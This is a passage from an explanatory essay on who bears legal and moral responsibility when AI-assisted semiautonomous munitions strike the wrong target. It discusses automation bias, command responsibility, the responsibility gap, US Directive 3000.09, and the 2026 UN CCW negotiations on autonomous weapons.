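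He cites early studies in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, but notes that researchers dispute this. The threat of prison could also make operators reject targets the system has correctly identified, so the case for a negligence offence is stronger where targets are rare and missing one endangers nobody.

Whichever standard applies, the prosecutor needs evidence of what the operator saw and thought. Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain fully why they validated a machine's choice. Nobody can give a full explanation in four seconds, and people sincerely invent reasons afterwards. A few words recorded before the strike, such as "long barrel, tracks", would be more useful, because an investigator could compare them with the video.

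### The commander's guilt

A commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if he knew, or should have known, about them and did not act to prevent or punish them. Coco shows why this rule probably can't be used to hold the person who launched the munition responsible. On the orthodox view, a subordinate must be a human being, which excludes the software. The operator can be a subordinate, but if she lacked the required mental element, she committed no crime for which her commander could answer.

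The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias have proposed that "crime" should here mean only a forbidden act, whether a person or a machine performed it. No court has adopted this reading, understandably, since it would make a commander guilty of a crime that no person committed.

A prosecutor might instead accuse the commander directly. The court's statute treats a person as intending a consequence if he knows that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who launches 1,000 munitions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting a wrong target, can be practically certain that some of them will. But he doesn't know which, and he hopes that none do. Every army that fires enough artillery is in the same position, and courts have not treated that certainty alone as an intention to attack civilians. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the commander had ignored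 a feasible way to lower the error rate, though this begins to resemble recklessness again.

In practice, armies often deal with such cases through discipline. In 2016, US Central Command announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general, over the air strike on the Kunduz hospital. Nobody faced criminal charges. The command's investigators found that some of the 16 had failed to follow the law of armed conflict, but they did not call the strike a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

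### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the moral problem its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that really chooses for itself, because its programmers may have warned that it might choose badly, its commander does not control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. People now call this problem the responsibility gap.

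Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than a munition with an image detector. His argument can still apply to a semiautonomous munition, even though a person approved the strike. If she could not tell whether the detector's label was right, the public can blame her for approving the strike, but she lacked the control that would make the blame fair.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents Elish studied, including Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash, the nearest human operator absorbed the blame, which protected the technology and the organisations behind it.

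Sparrow's worry and Elish's can both come true after the same strike. In the harvester case, a criminal court might acquit the operator because she honestly believed the harvester was a tank. Her army might still end her career, while the reviewer keeps his job and the manufacturer goes on to sell the next version.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that the people who chose to deploy the weapon are responsible even if they didn't know what mistakes it might make, because they knew that they didn't know. Many governments accept some version of this. In a United Nations transcript of the expert talks in Geneva, Peru's delegate supports the principle that accountability can't pass to machines and that machines should operate within a responsible chain of human command. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots to the same group, also welcomes that principle.

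The reply works well against Sparrow. People are responsible for the foreseeable results of risks they impose on others, even if they can't predict exactly who will be harmed. A driver with faulty brakes, for example, is responsible for hitting a pedestrian he could not have identified in advance. The reply is weaker in court, where prosecutors have to prove a particular person's state of mind.

"The people who chose to deploy it" can also include many people, from the minister who bought the weapon to the officer who launched it. It seems fair to give most of the blame to whoever could have prevented the death most easily. In the harvester case, that was the reviewer, who only had to read an appendix. The operator would have had to identify a harvester through dust in a few seconds. She would deserve much more of the blame if she had had a sharp picture and a minute to study it.

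### American policy and the 2023 declaration

The general law has no explicit rule about automation bias or how well a user must understand a weapon's software. Some newer policies do, but courts can't enforce them as they would a treaty.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force and to follow the laws of war, as Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes. This applies to semiautonomous weapons too. The Pentagon has deliberately not defined the appropriate level, reasoning that it differs between weapons and situations. Sari (2026), a legal paper on what it means for a weapon to select a target, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator, though someone who approves everything in half a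 second would still meet that definition.

The directive is more specific about design and training. Its January 2023 version requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Those personnel could be engineers at a test centre, so an army might comply even if its operators see only a label and a score. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semiautonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode designed to work autonomously.

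By late September 2026, the Pentagon had not released the update that President Trump ordered in June, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Indian news agency IANS.

The US also drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements suited to the context, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also define each system's uses, test it for those uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

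If the state in the harvester case had followed the declaration, the operator would have learned about the harvesters, or the weapon's defined uses would have excluded farmland in August. But the declaration is a promise rather than a treaty. It has no inspectors and gives the victims' families nothing they could use in court.

### The UN experts' text of September 2026

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The elements are not binding, but a treaty could use them as a starting point.

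The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting a few days later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance. It also covers accountability and lists measures to reduce risk. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

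The experts had met for 30 days over three years. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, IANS reports. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Fakti.bg, drawing on the same Washington Post article, says the review provision covered only "certain" military targets.

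The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. Other sources partly support its account. Austria's delegate told the later meeting that a few delegations, which he did not name, had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the US among those that weakened the text. According to IANS, the organisation also reported that the final version no longer mentions explainability, traceability, or the design and development of these weapons, and that it refers only to humanitarian law instead of international law more widely.

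These cuts affect an accident investigator more than a commander. A commander can still point to the requirement that expected effects be understandable, which preserves part of what "predictable" covered. But understanding what a weapon generally tends to do won't show an investigator why it struck this harvester, and with "traceability" removed, the text no longer calls on states to keep the means of finding out. Wood, who puts prediction before explanation, should mind the loss of "explainability" less than the loss of "reliable".

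The deleted requirement to review AI-identified targets might have been less effective than it seems. The operator in the harvester case did review the target, but only for four seconds. A review rule could protect people only if it addressed how much time and evidence the operator needs.

Türkiye, home of the Kargu-2's maker, joined the consensus with reservations, according to a United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the text's references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also holds that the text does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. A country that imports such a munition may therefore have to review it without the information its reviewers most need.

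### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. By early Saturday they had agreed on two more years of work. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

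Support for binding rules had been growing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. By November about 100 were in favour, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. The US, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

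Supporters want binding rules partly because they think technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Austria warned that many different national interpretations would undermine existing law. Another delegation argued in September that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings and the erosion of accountability among the dangers. The UN human rights office said weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

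Opponents reply that the law already covers these weapons. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully and that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. He thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The US has also argued that existing law is enough. Türkiye accepts the CCW as a place for discussion but doesn't want its work to lead to a binding instrument.

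The opponents are right that existing law already applies to these weapons. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But as the harvester case shows, the requirement to do "everything feasible" doesn't settle whether a commander must know a detector's weaknesses, or how long an operator should be able to look. If each state answers these questions for itself, the states with the most to gain from quick approvals will probably choose the loosest answers. New rules could settle these questions if they were specific enough.

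The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its 2021 position describes unpredictable weapons as ones whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This position goes further than the September text and could rule out some munitions that search with trained detectors. A Harpy might be allowed, since its crew can state its targeting rule in a sentence, but it would still be limited in where and how long it could search.

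Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross said 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier. If the next two years of talks also fail, those states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did in 1997 to ban antipersonnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind the US, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

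### Which rules reach a semiautonomous munition?

Much of this diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons, so a munition that needs an operator's approval may fall outside it. The answer differs from rule to rule:

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover a munition whose operator approves each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, precautions, proportionality | Binding | Yes |
| Weapons review under Additional Protocol I | Binding on states that joined the protocol | Yes |
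| Directive 3000.09 | Internal US policy | Yes, but without the senior review if it has no autonomous mode |
| Political Declaration | A political promise | Yes, if it uses AI |
| UN experts' text | Not binding | Possibly, if it is also capable of choosing targets itself |
| Red Cross proposals | Not law | Not while a person chooses each specific target |

The American directive goes by what designers intended a weapon to do. The UN experts considered this approach and rejected it. According to the chair, their description depends instead on what a system "is capable of". Suppose the harvester munition needs approval while its link works, but keeps searching and attacking by itself if the link fails. Calling it semiautonomous would not exclude it from the experts' description, because it can choose targets without a human.

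The chair also addressed the earlier case of an operator who orders strikes on any armoured vehicle inside a box on a map. In his account, a "specific group of targets" means one that people have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of objects and the system decides which ones to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. This closes a loophole left by a broad reading of the American directive. However, it is the chair's recorded understanding, and Türkiye insisted that it does not affect what states may agree later.

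A treaty built on this text would not cover a munition that cannot act without approval, even if its operator approves every target label without looking at it. Such a treaty could give armies a reason to keep an approval button on a weapon that in practice selects its own targets. The drafters have two years to prevent this. They could extend the duties on training and on understanding a weapon's effects to any weapon whose software proposes targets, whether or not someone must approve the strike.
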